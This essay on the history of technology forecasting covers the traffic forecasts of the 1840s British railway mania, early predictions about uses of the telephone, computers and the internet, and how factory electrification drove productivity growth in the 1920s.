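The forecasting method that had worked in the 1830s failed in the 1840s largely because of double counting, though the forecast for each line had looked reasonable on its own. Three or four of the railways seeking approval might suit a coach passenger crossing several counties, and each railway's traffic taker could count him. Parliamentary committees sometimes asked whether a forecast allowed for rival schemes, and the answer was usually no. John Stuart Mill had raised a similar worry in the 1830s, when he thought it absurd to suppose that the Great Western and the line to Southampton could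 both be profitable. Both were, which made the objection easier to dismiss ten years later. After the crash, a shareholders' committee of the York and North Midland Railway found that its branch to Harrogate took £10,557 a year instead of the £20,000 forecast. The promoters had expected a monopoly, but Harrogate now had three railways.

Odlyzko also calculates the most revenue the old method could have justified nationwide. Porter had estimated that coach passengers in Great Britain travelled 358 million miles in 1834. Doubling that and charging two pence a mile gives just under £6 million. Adding goods in their usual proportion, and adjusting for Scotland and for towns without a railway, brings the limit to about £9 million a year. The traffic takers' separate forecasts added up to at least £24 million.

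This second check is weaker than the first. Railways took in £14.4 million in 1851, 60 per cent more than the supposed maximum, because the economy grew and people became more used to travelling. An investor who relied on that maximum would have been right to avoid railway shares but would have badly underestimated how much people would use railways.

The new lines took in roughly £1,000 to £1,500 a mile each year, against an average forecast of about £2,000, and cost 50 to 100 per cent more than planned. The three companies that merged into the East Anglian Railway had promised Parliament that they would spend £8,786 a mile and take in £1,070 a mile each year. They spent £18,342, and as late as 1855 they were taking in £687. An index of railway shares fell by 64 per cent between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. Odlyzko finds that false accounts hid the poor results for a while but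 did not cause them. Many people had blamed fraud, especially by George Hudson, who controlled several large companies and had stolen from their shareholders.

### Where the passengers were going

Most Victorians assumed that railway passengers would mostly travel between the great cities at either end of a line, and that branches would pay by feeding people into the main line. Investors therefore favoured "direct lines", which ran as straight as possible and bypassed the towns in between. Sir Robert Peel, the prime minister when the boom began, strongly supported them. When one opened in 1847, he praised it by comparing it to a Roman road.

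The average passenger in the mid-1840s travelled 15 miles. Goods traffic was similar. Of about 109,000 tons that the London and South Western carried in the period for which Chaplin gave figures, only 21,000 went between London and Southampton. Building a direct line meant losing customers along the way to gain a small number of long journeys, and many branches carried people who did not want to go on to London.

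Henri-Guillaume Desart, a Belgian engineer, found a way to estimate this in advance. He worked out what economists now call a gravity model, in which traffic between two places rises with their populations and falls with the distance between them. In its simplest modern form,

trips = k × population of A × population of B ÷ distance²

where k is a constant fitted to known traffic. Suppose a city of 200,000 people has another city of the same size 200 miles away and a town of 20,000 people 20 miles away. The formula gives ten times as many trips to the town as to the distant city. Each trip is a tenth as long, so if passengers pay by the mile, the small town brings in as much money as the big city. A straight line that misses five such towns loses five times what it earns from its far end.

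According to Odlyzko, Desart's work became known in Britain in mid-1846, too late to affect most of the plans, and was too unfamiliar to persuade many people. James Morrison, a merchant banker and member of Parliament, discussed it that July with the contractor Samuel Morton Peto. Both men said local traffic was important but kept supporting direct lines.

To judge a railway's prospects, a forecaster had to know that most journeys were short and that traffic would keep growing. Few people knew even one of these facts. The engineer John Hawkshaw understood local traffic by 1838, when he criticised Brunel's plans for the Great Western, but the company's directors preferred Brunel's view. Hawkshaw did not account for steady growth until after 1845. Morrison told the House of Commons in 1836 that growth would continue, but he seems to have overlooked local traffic, since early in 1846 he was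 still complaining that railways took roundabout routes. Lardner accepted steady growth by 1841 and published the figures on short journeys in 1846.

These mistakes also affected the layout of the railway network. Mark Casson has designed an alternative network that would have served Britain in 1914 with 13,000 miles of track instead of 20,000, and he blames much of the waste on Parliament's failure to plan. Odlyzko doubts that planners would have done better, since they shared the general enthusiasm for direct lines. Hawkshaw said much the same to a meeting of railway experts in 1852, and nobody there contradicted him.

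### The critics and what they predicted

Most of the railway boom's powerful opponents worried about the wrong thing. From July 1845 *The Times* warned that the country could not find the money for so many railways. James Wilson, the editor of *The Economist*, estimated that Britain had about £60 million a year in savings for all new investment, and he predicted that heavy railway spending would raise wages and interest rates. Both papers said the country could afford to spend £20 million or perhaps £30 million a year on railways. Spending averaged £33 million a year in 1846–49, only slightly more than that, but investors still lost heavily.

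Neither paper warned clearly at the height of the boom that the finished lines would not pay. In November 1845, with share prices 10 to 15 per cent below their peak, Wilson advised shareholders in established railways not to sell. His paper also misjudged the size of the network. At the end of 1843 it declared the system practically complete, and in 1854 it predicted that railways would reach every farmhouse.

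Lardner came closest to the truth. In October 1846 he pointed out in the *Edinburgh Review* that the existing lines needed revenue of £3,000 a mile to return 5 per cent. Parliament had approved about 9,000 miles, and for these to earn the same return, the public would have to spend £27 million a year on railway transport and make 153 million journeys instead of 34 million. He wrote that the subject opened "many curious and interesting views" but did not pursue it. In 1860, with more than 10,000 miles open, revenue was still only £26.4 million.

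Lardner never told his readers that they would lose their money, and hardly any reviewer noticed the passage. Odlyzko suspects that living in Paris kept Lardner from sharing the general excitement. *The Era*, a small weekly for publicans that mostly covered sport and theatre, warned of a bubble even earlier. It was the first paper Odlyzko found that did so, but it offered opinions and no calculations.

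Morrison made the most impressive long-range forecast. In an 1846 pamphlet, he suggested that in "some 20 or 30 years" railway profits might equal the interest on the national debt, which was £28 million a year. At a 5 per cent return, profits of that size would require £560 million of capital. Railway capital reached £560 million in 1872, and profits reached £28 million in 1875, when the return was about 4.5 per cent.

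Morrison understood steady growth far better than his contemporaries, but his forecast was also partly lucky. He based his £560 million on the size of the national debt, not on a study of how many railways Britain would need. In March of the same year *The Times* also made a 30-year forecast, predicting £1,000 million of capital earning £50 million a year. Capital took 44 years to reach that level, and earnings did not reach it until just before the First World War. Morrison's record also looks better because of survivorship bias, since Odlyzko picked out his success from a very large literature after the event. Morrison was campaigning against excessive railway profits, and he seems not to have noticed that investors expected the money within five years.

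Even after the crash, well-informed people misjudged the forecasts. William Newmarch, an eminent economic statistician and banker, wrote in 1857 that the traffic takers, despite their extravagance, had been "unable to imagine a rate of progress so rapid" as the one that followed. By then railway revenue was £23 million a year, close to what the forecasts of 1844–46 had implied for the early 1850s. Newmarch was comparing those forecasts with traffic that had had several extra years to grow. For shareholders who had paid for the lines in 1847, that delay turned a reasonable investment into a very poor one.

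### Were the investors irrational?

Odlyzko calls the boom a "collective hallucination". He argues that newspapers and government returns contained the figures needed to show that railway shares were overpriced, but that for several years almost nobody did the easy arithmetic. He takes this as proof that the market was inefficient, meaning that prices did not reflect public information.

Gareth Campbell and John Turner, financial historians at Queen's University Belfast, portray the investors as more rational. They argue that share prices at the peak were roughly in line with the dividends railways were paying and with near-term dividend growth. In their view, prices fell because dividends fell, and investors erred by looking only a short way ahead. They also reject the common view that naive newcomers created the boom, whereas Odlyzko describes most of the investors as new to the share market.

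One episode partly supports both accounts. In August 1846 George Carr Glyn, chairman of the newly merged London and North Western Railway, told shareholders that he personally thought the company could not keep up its 10 per cent dividend. Some of his audience left at once to sell. Shares that had sold for £234 to £236 the day before the meeting were at about £223 the day after. Investors cared about dividends and responded within hours to news about them, as Campbell and Turner would expect. But they reacted only once the chairman had spoken, although they could have worked out the problem from the number of miles of railway Parliament had approved.

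The two sides agree that investors failed to foresee how far dividends would fall, but disagree about how easy it was to foresee. Odlyzko's calculation of the revenue required is simple, and Lardner published a version of it in one of the country's best-known journals, so the failure is hard to excuse completely. But Odlyzko knew the outcome and had tables of national income that nobody had in 1845. A careful investor at that time would have seen rising dividends, forecasts from the 1830s that had come true, and critics who had wrongly predicted disaster then. He could check the forecast for his own line and find it sound. The error appeared only in the total for all lines, which no traffic taker, engineer or committee had the job of working out.

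### Poor investments and useful railways

Shareholders lost money partly because customers benefited from lower fares and competing lines. Early forecasts assumed a fare of two pence a mile, but the average was 1.8 pence in 1845 and 1.5 pence in 1848. Rival lines to the same town hurt both companies but made travel more convenient for residents. Miller (2003), in *railway.com*, argues that most of the return on the new technology therefore went to its users. By 1870 Britain had more railway than France relative to its area and population. Private investors had paid for Britain's railways, while French taxpayers had covered part of the cost of France's.

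Miller, who was writing for a free-market think tank, criticises the duplicate lines less than Casson does. The railways' contribution to British productivity growth did not follow the fortunes of their owners. It was larger in the twenty years after the crash than in the twenty years before it. In 1855 *The Economist* called the railways "great failures" commercially, though an honour to the age mechanically.

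John Ramsay McCulloch, the best-known British economist of the 1840s, predicted from 1832 onwards that railways would greatly benefit the country but be a poor investment for their owners. For more than a decade he was too pessimistic about owners' returns, because the lines of the 1830s did better than he expected. In 1846 he called railways "all but miraculous" and warned that a large share of the new schemes would ruin their backers.

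## Predictions of what telephones, computers and the internet would be used for

Traffic takers could forecast railway passenger numbers by counting the people who already travelled the same routes by coach. Forecasters of the telephone, the computer and the internet had no such count, because people came to use these technologies largely for things they had not done before.

John Carty, one of America's leading telephone engineers, predicted both what the wireless telephone could do and how people would use it. In 1891 he wrote that telephoning without wires looked possible and that in theory only the curvature of the earth limited its range, according to Elon University's *1870s*, a collection of old predictions about the telephone. If anything he was too cautious, since in 1915 his company's engineers sent speech by radio from Virginia to Paris. In 1915 Carty expected the wireless telephone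 mainly to reach places where nobody could string a wire, and to feed calls into the wired network. Rosenberg, in *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, quotes him alongside the inventor of radio, Guglielmo Marconi, who expected his customers to be steamship companies, newspapers and navies that needed to send private messages. Ten years later millions of Americans owned radio sets and used them to listen to broadcasts.

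### What people expected of the telephone

For the telephone's centenary in 1976, Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, and his co-workers collected predictions of its social effects made between 1876 and the Second World War. They read journalists, historians and sociologists as well as the people who built the system, and asked which forecasts had come true, which had not, and why. *Forecasting the Internet* (Dieboldt, Kastendike and colleagues, 2002) based a study of internet predictions on Pool's work.

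Alexander Graham Bell made the best forecast, in a March 1878 letter to investors in a new British telephone company. Most telephones then joined only two points, such as an office and a factory, and the first commercial exchange had opened two months earlier. Bell described a network like gas and water mains, with branch wires running from homes, shops and factories to a central office that could connect any two of them. More wires would join the central offices of different cities. He admitted that the plan was not yet practical.

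All of this happened, but slowly. Bell's system had nearly 600,000 telephones by 1900 and 5.8 million by 1910, according to Elon University, and only about half of American households had one in the mid-1940s. Bell's letter correctly predicted how people would use the telephone, but it gave no dates, so its timing can't be judged. SPARK Museum's *A Nation United by Telephone* repeats a bolder version, in which he predicted that every American home and business would accept the telephone like gas and water.

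Other well-informed people expected much less of the telephone. In 1875 Elisha Gray, who came within hours of beating Bell to the patent office, told his lawyer that the talking telegraph had no commercial value at present. Late in 1876 William Orton, the president of Western Union, turned down an offer to buy Bell's patents for $100,000, according to American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* (2026). His company had sent nearly 20 million telegrams that year. A scornful committee report that called the telephone hardly more than a toy appears in many histories but may be apocryphal.

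William Preece, who had doubted that anyone could subdivide the electric light, also doubted that Britain needed telephones. He said in 1878 that Americans wanted telephones because they were short of servants, while Britain had plenty of messengers and errand boys. Britain did adopt the telephone more slowly than America, but partly because Preece's employer, the Post Office, protected its telegraphs from competition.

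Enthusiasts also made mistakes, such as predicting that the telephone would defeat crime. Pool found that this prediction came from journalists and reformers, not from telephone developers or law enforcement experts. Others expected the telephone to help criminals. Many hoped it would bring world peace, including Carty, who thought a worldwide telephone system would require a common language and join all peoples in brotherhood.

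Pool concluded that the best forecasters were people such as Bell and Theodore Vail, the telephone company's general manager, who understood the technology and needed a plan to make it profitable. They had to ask who would subscribe and what it would cost to reach them. Historians, social scientists and journalists had produced very few significant forecasts.

This finding is limited evidence for trusting people with both technical and commercial knowledge. Pool studied a technology that had succeeded, and its promoters had decades to make their own predictions come true. He couldn't calculate hit rates, because nobody knows how many forecasts each group made. American Heritage also quotes him as saying that establishing outcomes afterwards, which he called "post-diction", is almost as hard as predicting them.

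The promoters also missed one of the telephone's main uses, social conversation, which Bell and Vail foresaw far less well than the network itself. Fischer (1990), who studied the history of American telephone advertising, found that promoters thought of the telephone as a descendant of the telegraph and assumed people would use it the same way. According to the University of Houston, early advertisements recommended it for news, grocery orders and urgent messages, and discouraged gossip. Customers chatted on it anyway, and Fischer credits them with turning it into a way of keeping up with friends and family.

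Other early promoters thought the telephone would be used for entertainment. Bell impressed the judges at the Philadelphia exhibition of 1876 by reciting Hamlet's soliloquy over the wire. In 1893 Theodore Puskas started a telephone newspaper in Hungary that carried news, stock prices, concerts and lectures, and eventually gained more than 6,000 subscribers. Radio later provided the same service more cheaply and without wires, although its inventor had expected it to work like the telephone.

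### Computers as calculating machines

Douglas Hartree told Vivian Bowden, whose job was to sell computers for the manufacturer Ferranti, that the three computers in Cambridge, Manchester and Teddington would be enough for Britain. Hartree was well informed about computers. According to *Reckoners*, a history of early computers, most people in Britain first heard of an electronic digital computer from his 1946 note in *Nature* about the American ENIAC.

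Howard Aiken, who designed Harvard's first large calculating machines, supposedly made a similar estimate for the United States. In different versions of the story, he said the country would need two, three, six or ten computers. Cohen (1998) went back to the documents for *Howard Aiken on the number of computers needed for the nation* and found that Aiken had said one or two computers would be enough, but only for one special kind of use.

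He was more clearly wrong in 1956. Rosenberg quotes him as saying that it would be "the most amazing coincidence that I have ever encountered" if a machine designed to solve differential equations turned out to suit a department store's billing. IBM was already selling computers to businesses.

Both men thought of computers as machines for scientific calculation. This picture makes a small market seem reasonable, because

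machines needed = calculation to be done ÷ calculation one machine can do

ENIAC was about 500 times as fast as the electromechanical machines before it. If the amount of calculation had stayed the same, fewer machines would have been needed. But it grew enormously, partly because firms began to use computers for payrolls, stock control and airline bookings, which a mathematician would not have counted as calculation. The railway traffic takers had allowed for growth by at least doubling the traffic they counted.

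Rosenberg partly excuses the early estimates. ENIAC contained 18,000 vacuum tubes and filled a room more than 100 feet long, and a machine like that had few possible buyers. He thinks people mainly failed to foresee how small, cheap and reliable computers would become, which would explain why they misjudged what computers would be used for.

But J. Lyons, a British company that ran tea shops and bakeries, saw a use for computers in offices without foreseeing the transistor. In 1947 it sent two managers to America to study office methods. They knew far less than Hartree about computers but much more about what clerks did, and they came back recommending a computer for clerical work. Lyons helped to pay for the Cambridge machine, adapted its design, and by the end of 1951 was using its own vacuum-tube computer, LEO, to calculate the cost of its bakeries' output.

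### Licklider's network

J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist, studied his own working day and found that about 85 per cent of what he had considered thinking time went on preparing to think, through tasks such as finding information and plotting graphs. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) he predicted that within 10 or 15 years computer centres would take over the functions of libraries, and that communication lines would connect the centres to one another and to individual users.

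In 1968, J.C.R. Licklider and Robert Taylor, who worked for the US Defense Department's research agency, predicted in *The Computer as a Communication Device* that in a few years people would communicate more effectively through a machine than face to face. They also expected online communities to form around common interests instead of common location, and asked whether access would be a privilege or a right.

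The ARPANET connected its first four sites at the end of 1969. Lawrence Roberts, who managed its construction, wrote in 1967 that exchanging messages was not an important reason to connect scientific computers. He expected researchers to use the network mainly to share distant machines and programs. By 1973, according to an often-repeated estimate, email made up three-quarters of the traffic.

Licklider therefore foresaw the main use better than the engineer in charge, but he was much less accurate about timing. Most Americans had no access to a computer network until the late 1990s, and the online library arrived decades later than he expected. He and Taylor also wrote that unemployment would disappear, because adapting the network's software to each new generation of computers would take so much work. Like Bell, they had some control over the outcome, since each had run the office that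 paid for much of this research.

### Two sceptics in 1995

By 1995 the internet was open to the public, and some of the people who knew it best were unimpressed. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer and computer manager known for tracking down a hacker who had broken into his laboratory's machines, wrote about it in *Newsweek* that February. He dismissed the idea that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet. He said no online database would replace the daily newspaper, and that his local shopping mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month.

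Stoll's description of the internet was mostly accurate. He had searched for the date of the Battle of Trafalgar and found hundreds of files in no useful order. He also complained that there was no trustworthy way to send money. He wrongly treated these problems as permanent, much as Preece had treated the resistance of his lamps. Amazon opened its online bookshop that July, and better search engines and secure payments soon followed. Even so, online sales were still only about one per cent of American retail sales five years later, in 2000.

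Robert Metcalfe, who co-invented Ethernet, the standard way of connecting computers in an office, made a more precise forecast in December 1995, when he wrote that the internet would collapse catastrophically in 1996. It had some large failures but did not collapse, and in 1997 he blended his column with some liquid and ate it in front of an audience. Because his forecast was about the internet's performance and had a date, everyone could agree that it was wrong.

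Fred Hapgood, writing in *Wired* in 1995, described some internet veterans' objections to people making telephone calls over the network, according to Elon University. These veterans saw it as a place for exchanging information, and they resented teenagers using it to chat. Telephone companies had tried to discourage gossip for much the same reason, and neither group succeeded.

### Traffic that doubled every 100 days

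Stoll and Metcalfe underestimated the internet, but the companies that carried its traffic greatly overestimated how fast it would grow. Executives at UUNET, the internet business of the telephone company WorldCom, claimed for years that traffic was doubling every 100 days. They included John Sidgmore and Mike O'Dell (Odlyzko, 2008, *Technology manias*). In May 2000 O'Dell predicted that traffic would grow by a factor of one million or ten million in the next five years, although even doubling every 100 days would give a factor of only about 310,000.

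Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, then at AT&T's research laboratories, estimated the growth from what data they could find. From their first paper, *The size and growth rate of the internet* (1998), onwards, they found that traffic was doubling about once a year. Over three years, or 1,095 days, the two rates give

doubling every 100 days: 2^(1,095 ÷ 100) ≈ 1,980 times as much traffic

doubling every year: 2^3 = 8 times as much traffic

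The table starts from their estimate for the end of 1997 and shows what the claimed rate would have produced. The figures are terabytes a month on the main American networks.

| December | Coffman and Odlyzko's estimate | If traffic had doubled every 100 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 2,500–4,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 31,000–50,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 390,000–630,000 |
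| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 4.9–7.9 million |

All American long-distance voice calls came to about 53,000 terabytes a month at the end of 2000, so the claim implied at least ninety times as much internet traffic as voice traffic. CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, made a similar check. Doubling every 90 days for six years multiplies traffic by about 16 million. To generate that much, 500 million people would each have had to use a fast connection around the clock, when most people still had slow modems and were online for about an hour a day.

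The claim was true in 1995 and 1996, when the public discovered the web and traffic grew about a hundredfold, doubling every three or four months. But the government-funded backbone closed in 1995, and the private companies that replaced it did not publish their traffic. Forecasters therefore went on quoting the rate from those two exceptional years, and few outsiders could check it. There were warning signs, since WorldCom claimed tenfold annual growth while its rival Global Crossing talked about traffic doubling once a year. In *off-topic* (2010), Odlyzko asked a mailing list of network engineers what they remembered of the period, and one who had been active in 2000 replied that traffic had grown nowhere near as fast as claimed.

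Odlyzko estimates that American companies wasted about $100 billion on long-distance fibre between 1998 and 2001. Even if they had predicted the growth of traffic correctly, they might have overestimated how much fibre they needed, because engineers kept finding ways to send more data down each fibre. By Rosenberg's figures, the standard transmission speed rose more than twelvefold between the mid-1970s and the early 1990s.

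Doubling every year is still very fast, and amounts to eightfold growth in three years. Long-distance voice traffic was growing by about 8 per cent a year, and a cautious telephone executive who assumed the same rate for the internet would have expected growth of only 26 per cent over those three years. That forecast would have been about six times too low, while UUNET's was nearly 250 times too high.

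Investors who believed in impossible volumes of internet traffic had little idea which uses would make money. Odlyzko recalls that in 2000 people widely thought online search and online advertising had no business case. In 1998 Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, had predicted that search engines funded by advertising would be biased towards advertisers, and had called for a competitive academic one. Odlyzko counts this as a mistaken prediction. They were wrong at least about how their search engine would make money, though many of Google's critics would say they were right about the bias.

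### Why uses are hard to foresee

The economic historian Rosenberg argues that people first see a new technology as a way to replace an existing one or get around its limitations. Bell's telephone patent was for an improvement in telegraphy. In the 1830s and 1840s, many Americans expected railways to feed traffic to the canals from places where the ground was unsuitable for digging more canals. For a long time, the steam engine was used only to pump water out of flooded mines.

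He also argues that later uses often depend on inventions that do not yet exist. Bell Laboratories' patent lawyers at first refused to patent the laser because light had never mattered to telephone companies, which was true at the time. A laser is little use to a telephone company without optical fibre, and in the early 1960s fibre was too crude to carry calls. The internet Stoll described similarly still needed good search engines and secure payments.

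Rosenberg calls his evidence anecdotal, and it includes the doubtful story about Thomas Watson and the market for computers. He chose inventions that became important, so nearly all his examples are of people expecting too little. They can't show whether forecasters usually underestimate new uses. Forecasters can also overestimate how quickly people will adopt new uses, as they did during the fibre boom.

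*The manifold problems of technology forecasting* describes the mistake of expecting a new technology to replace an old one completely. People on both sides of the early railway debates thought that trains would do away with horses. But passengers and goods still had to reach the station, and the number of horses in Britain kept rising until 1905. This mistake is compatible with Rosenberg's account, although the two seem to conflict, because someone can base their idea of what a new technology will do on the old one and still be wrong about what will happen to the old one.

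The forecasters who got uses right also reasoned from older technologies. Bell thought of gas and water mains, and Licklider of libraries. Vail was running the national railway mail when he first saw a telephone and immediately understood its potential, according to History of Computer Communications' *Vail Joins the Bell Telephone Company*. Unlike the forecasters who got uses wrong, they compared services instead of devices. A telephone resembles a telegraph as a device, but to a customer a telephone exchange is more like the water supply or the post.

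David Sarnoff, who had started in radio as a telegraph operator, proposed a "radio music box" for the home. In 1920 he forecast sales of $75 million in the first three years. His company, RCA, began selling sets to the public in 1922 and had sold about $83 million worth by the end of 1924. His forecast was close, though he was one of the people in charge of selling the radios.

Puskas's telephone newspaper shows that a clear idea of what customers want does not guarantee success. Forecasters can also be right about a use but wrong about when it will arrive. In 1912 S. C. Gilfillan, who wrote about invention, predicted that people would watch performances at home by electric means and gave the date as 1930. Television did not reach most American homes until the 1950s.

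Video calls took even longer. Kate Field, a journalist who knew Bell, predicted in 1878 that people hundreds of miles apart would see each other as they talked. AT&T began selling a video telephone service in 1970 and hoped to have a million sets in use by 1980, but the service attracted only a few hundred subscribers. The calls were expensive, and subscribers had hardly anyone to call. Video calls became common in the twenty-first century, once people had fast connections, and cameras in the computers and phones they had bought for other reasons.

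## Predictions of what electricity would do to factories and growth

Unlike the telephone or the computer, the electric motor had an obvious use from the start, because it could replace the steam engines and water wheels that already drove factory machines. It was harder to see that motors would let manufacturers rearrange the whole factory, and that doing so would be worth far more than the coal saved. Several engineers understood this in the 1890s, but economists were still arguing forty years later about what it meant for growth.

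### From one shaft to many motors

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes steam-powered factories in which one engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the motion from these line shafts to shorter countershafts and then down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts and belts turned all day, however few machines were running. If a shaft broke, all the machines in a room stopped. By estimates of the time, turning the shafts alone used between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

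At first manufacturers replaced the engine with a big motor and kept the shafts. In 1895 one motor at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms. In the next arrangement, group drive, each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. Managers could then stop one department while another worked, and could put departments in separate wings, which long shafts had made awkward. Unit drive gave every machine its own motor, so a faulty motor stopped only one machine. With no shafts overhead, machines could stand in the order of the work, and cranes could travel anywhere in the building.

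Unit drive was expensive because each machine needed a motor strong enough for its heaviest load, while a group motor needed only enough power for the group's average load. Together, the motors for unit drive often had five to seven times the capacity of a single group motor.

The saving in fuel could not justify much expense. Energy made up between 0.5 and 3 per cent of the cost of a factory's product, and group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent. Even at the top of both ranges, that lowers total cost by

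0.03 × 0.25 = 0.75%

A better layout could affect the other 97 per cent or more. *Mechanization in Industry* (Jerome, 1934), an economist's survey of American factories, found that moving materials accounted for over a fifth of the average wage bill, according to the summary in *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025).

### What the engineers foresaw

In 1891 the mechanical engineer H. C. Spaulding urged manufacturers to adopt group drive, and said that a printer could already equip a works without a single shaft or belt. Most engineers of the 1890s thought it extravagant to eliminate shafts and belts entirely. Charles Emery called a motor on every tool an "extreme view" in the debate on *Electric Power in Factories and Mills*, a paper that Francis Crocker and two colleagues presented in 1895. In the same debate, Oberlin Smith said that motors had such other advantages that it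 hardly mattered whether they used 5 or 20 per cent more or less power. One speaker expected small electric cranes to transform the handling of materials, since workers often spent longer loading and unloading a piece than cutting it.

Devine quotes Crocker, a professor of electrical engineering at Columbia University, as telling a technical meeting in 1901 that electricity often raised factories' output by 20 or 30 per cent, or even more, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workmen. Crocker called this electricity's most important advantage. He was summarising manufacturers' reports, so this was a forecast only in that he expected other factories to have the same experience. He also had a reason to be enthusiastic, because he was a founder of Crocker-Wheeler, which made electric motors.

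An engineer from that company admitted that its salesmen had predicted the wrong benefit. They had won customers by promising to cut coal bills by 20 to 60 per cent, but the customers then found larger savings that nobody had promised. Samuel Vauclain, who ran the Baldwin Locomotive Works, said he would have installed electric motors even if they had needed several times as much power as shafts and belts.

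Devine, in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, gives some of the reports behind such claims. The US Government Printing Office measured the electricity its presses used per impression. Separate motors used 12 per cent less than group drive when all 13 presses were running, and about 40 per cent less when only five were. But the office's chief electrician thought these savings insignificant beside a 15 per cent rise in output. A cotton company in Rhode Island reported that its output rose by more than 25 per cent.

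These reports came from satisfied customers, and manufacturers who had wasted their money were less likely to describe it to a technical society. Damron provides a fairer test. He used state records to follow 714 cotton mills in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926 and estimated

productivity of a mill in a given year = β × (1 if electrified, 0 if not) + mill effect + year effect + error

The mill effect removes lasting differences between mills, such as a good site, and the year effect removes changes that affected all mills. β then measures how much a mill gained after electrifying, compared with mills that did not electrify. Output per worker rose by 10 per cent and total factor productivity by 9 per cent. If some mills hired a better manager in the same year as they bought motors, these estimates would exaggerate the effect of electrification.

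Crocker's figures were therefore about two or three times too high for cotton mills. In other North Carolina industries, electrified factories produced over 30 per cent more per worker than the rest, partly because better factories were more likely to electrify. When Damron compared the same factories in 1915 and 1920, he found a smaller gain.

Crocker and his colleagues were right about the source of the gain, which appears to have been better organisation. The mills used more power and more spindles per worker after electrifying, but this explained little of the improvement. Mills that ran entirely on electricity also did much better than those that kept some steam or water power. Engineers had also advertised greater flexibility and better quality, but Damron's data show no sign of either. Electrified mills were no more likely to run a night shift, a rough measure of flexibility, and did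 not make more valuable cloth from each pound of cotton, a rough measure of quality.

### How long factories took to change

Engineers were less reliable about timing. In 1904 G. S. Dunn felt "perfectly confident" that manufacturers would soon put separate motors on even very small machines. This arrangement, called unit drive, became the most common only after the First World War. As late as 1926 an engineer at General Electric found it hard to say which drive system was better without knowing a factory's exact conditions, and a shoe factory in Maine kept its motor-driven line shaft until 1962. Dunn made a mistake that Engerman considers common among forecasters, which is to describe a system's eventual state and pay little attention to how long it will take to reach it.

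F. B. Duncan made a more useful prediction at about the same time. He said that electric drive would make no permanent advance until manufacturers completely redesigned their machine tools to suit the motor. He gave no date, but this condition implied a long wait. A 1928 textbook still described building motors into the tools as only a "trend".

The table uses Devine's figures to show how electric motors spread through American manufacturing. The second column gives electric motors' share of the power capacity used to drive machines, and the third gives the share of motor capacity that ran on electricity bought from a utility. The last two columns are indexes with 1879 as 100.

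| Year | Electric share of drive | Share on purchased power | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1889 | under 1% | – | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 5% | 37% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 36% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 57% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 64% | 322 | 75 |

Nobody collected national figures on group and unit drive, so Devine used textbooks, technical debates and the design of tools to date the change. The table therefore understates how much factories changed in the 1920s, when many that already had motors switched from group to unit drive.

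Factory owners had good reasons to delay switching to electricity. Most would not scrap a working steam plant, and until utilities grew large, many had to generate their own power. Erskine (1906) adds in *Electric Power Transmission in Works and Factories* that owners had put off buying motors partly because they expected, correctly by his account, that prices would fall sharply. He thought prices had reached the bottom, barring an entirely new discovery.

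In North Carolina the share of cotton mills using electricity rose from 5 per cent in 1905 to 83 per cent in 1926. Damron finds that mills with steam engines switched more readily than those with water wheels. In other industries, factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to electrify, and so were companies with more capital.

*Powering Up Productivity* compares industries and counties across the United States between 1890 and 1940, and finds that labour productivity rose quickly where electricity arrived and that the gains lasted. If so, the forty-year delay between the opening of the Pearl Street station and the national surge in productivity arose less because factories struggled to use their motors than because others did not yet have motors or could not yet buy cheap power. But Damron's weak results for partly electrified mills show that reorganisation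 also mattered. A forecaster in 1900 needed to know about the cost of power, the age of existing factories and the supply of capital as well as about motors.

### The surge of the 1920s

David and Wright (1999) show in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. Output per unit of capital, which had fallen for forty years, rose by half.

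Would Crocker's figures have led anyone to expect this? Suppose an economist in 1901 had believed them, taken 25 per cent as the gain per factory, and also guessed exactly how far motors would spread. The predicted rise in output per hour would have been

rise = increase in electric share × gain per factory

1899–1929: 0.74 × 25% ≈ 18%

1919–1929: 0.25 × 25% ≈ 6%

Output per hour actually rose by about 120 per cent over the thirty years and by 72 per cent in the last ten. The calculation leaves out the move from group to unit drive and the new factories that firms designed around electricity, so it understates electricity's effect. According to Damron, growth-accounting studies attribute between a quarter and a half of manufacturing's productivity growth in the 1920s to electrification.

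David and Wright argue that the labour market accounted for much of the rest. War and then the laws of the early 1920s ended mass immigration from Europe, which had brought in more than a million people a year before 1914. Relative to other prices, industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 per cent higher than a decade earlier. Employers hired more selectively and tried harder to keep their workers, just as cheap power and a boom in investment allowed them to build new plants. Engineers in 1901 could hardly have predicted the immigration laws from their knowledge of electric motors.

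They also argue that productivity growth must have sped up for a reason common to all of manufacturing, because it did so in 13 of 14 groups of industries. They borrow the economist Arnold Harberger's distinction between growth that rises evenly, like yeast, and growth that springs up in scattered places, like mushrooms. Britain offers some support, since it built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and output per unit of capital rose in every group of its manufacturing industries between 1924 and 1937. But total factor productivity grew by 1.9 per cent a year there, much more slowly than in America, which suggests that the same motors raised productivity more in some countries than in others.

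In 2019 Gerben Bakker, Nicholas Crafts and Pieter Woltjer rejected the yeast interpretation, in which one dominant technology such as electricity raised productivity everywhere. They found many separate sources of innovation in their new estimates for American industries from 1899 to 1941. If they are right, a perfect forecast of electrification would have missed much of the growth of the 1920s.

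Electricity also changed which jobs people did. Gaggl, Gray and colleagues estimate that electricity accounts for more than half of the growth in the number of machine operatives and more than a quarter of the fall in the number of farmers. The engineers' debates about shafts and motors, as Devine reports them, did not cover effects outside the factory.

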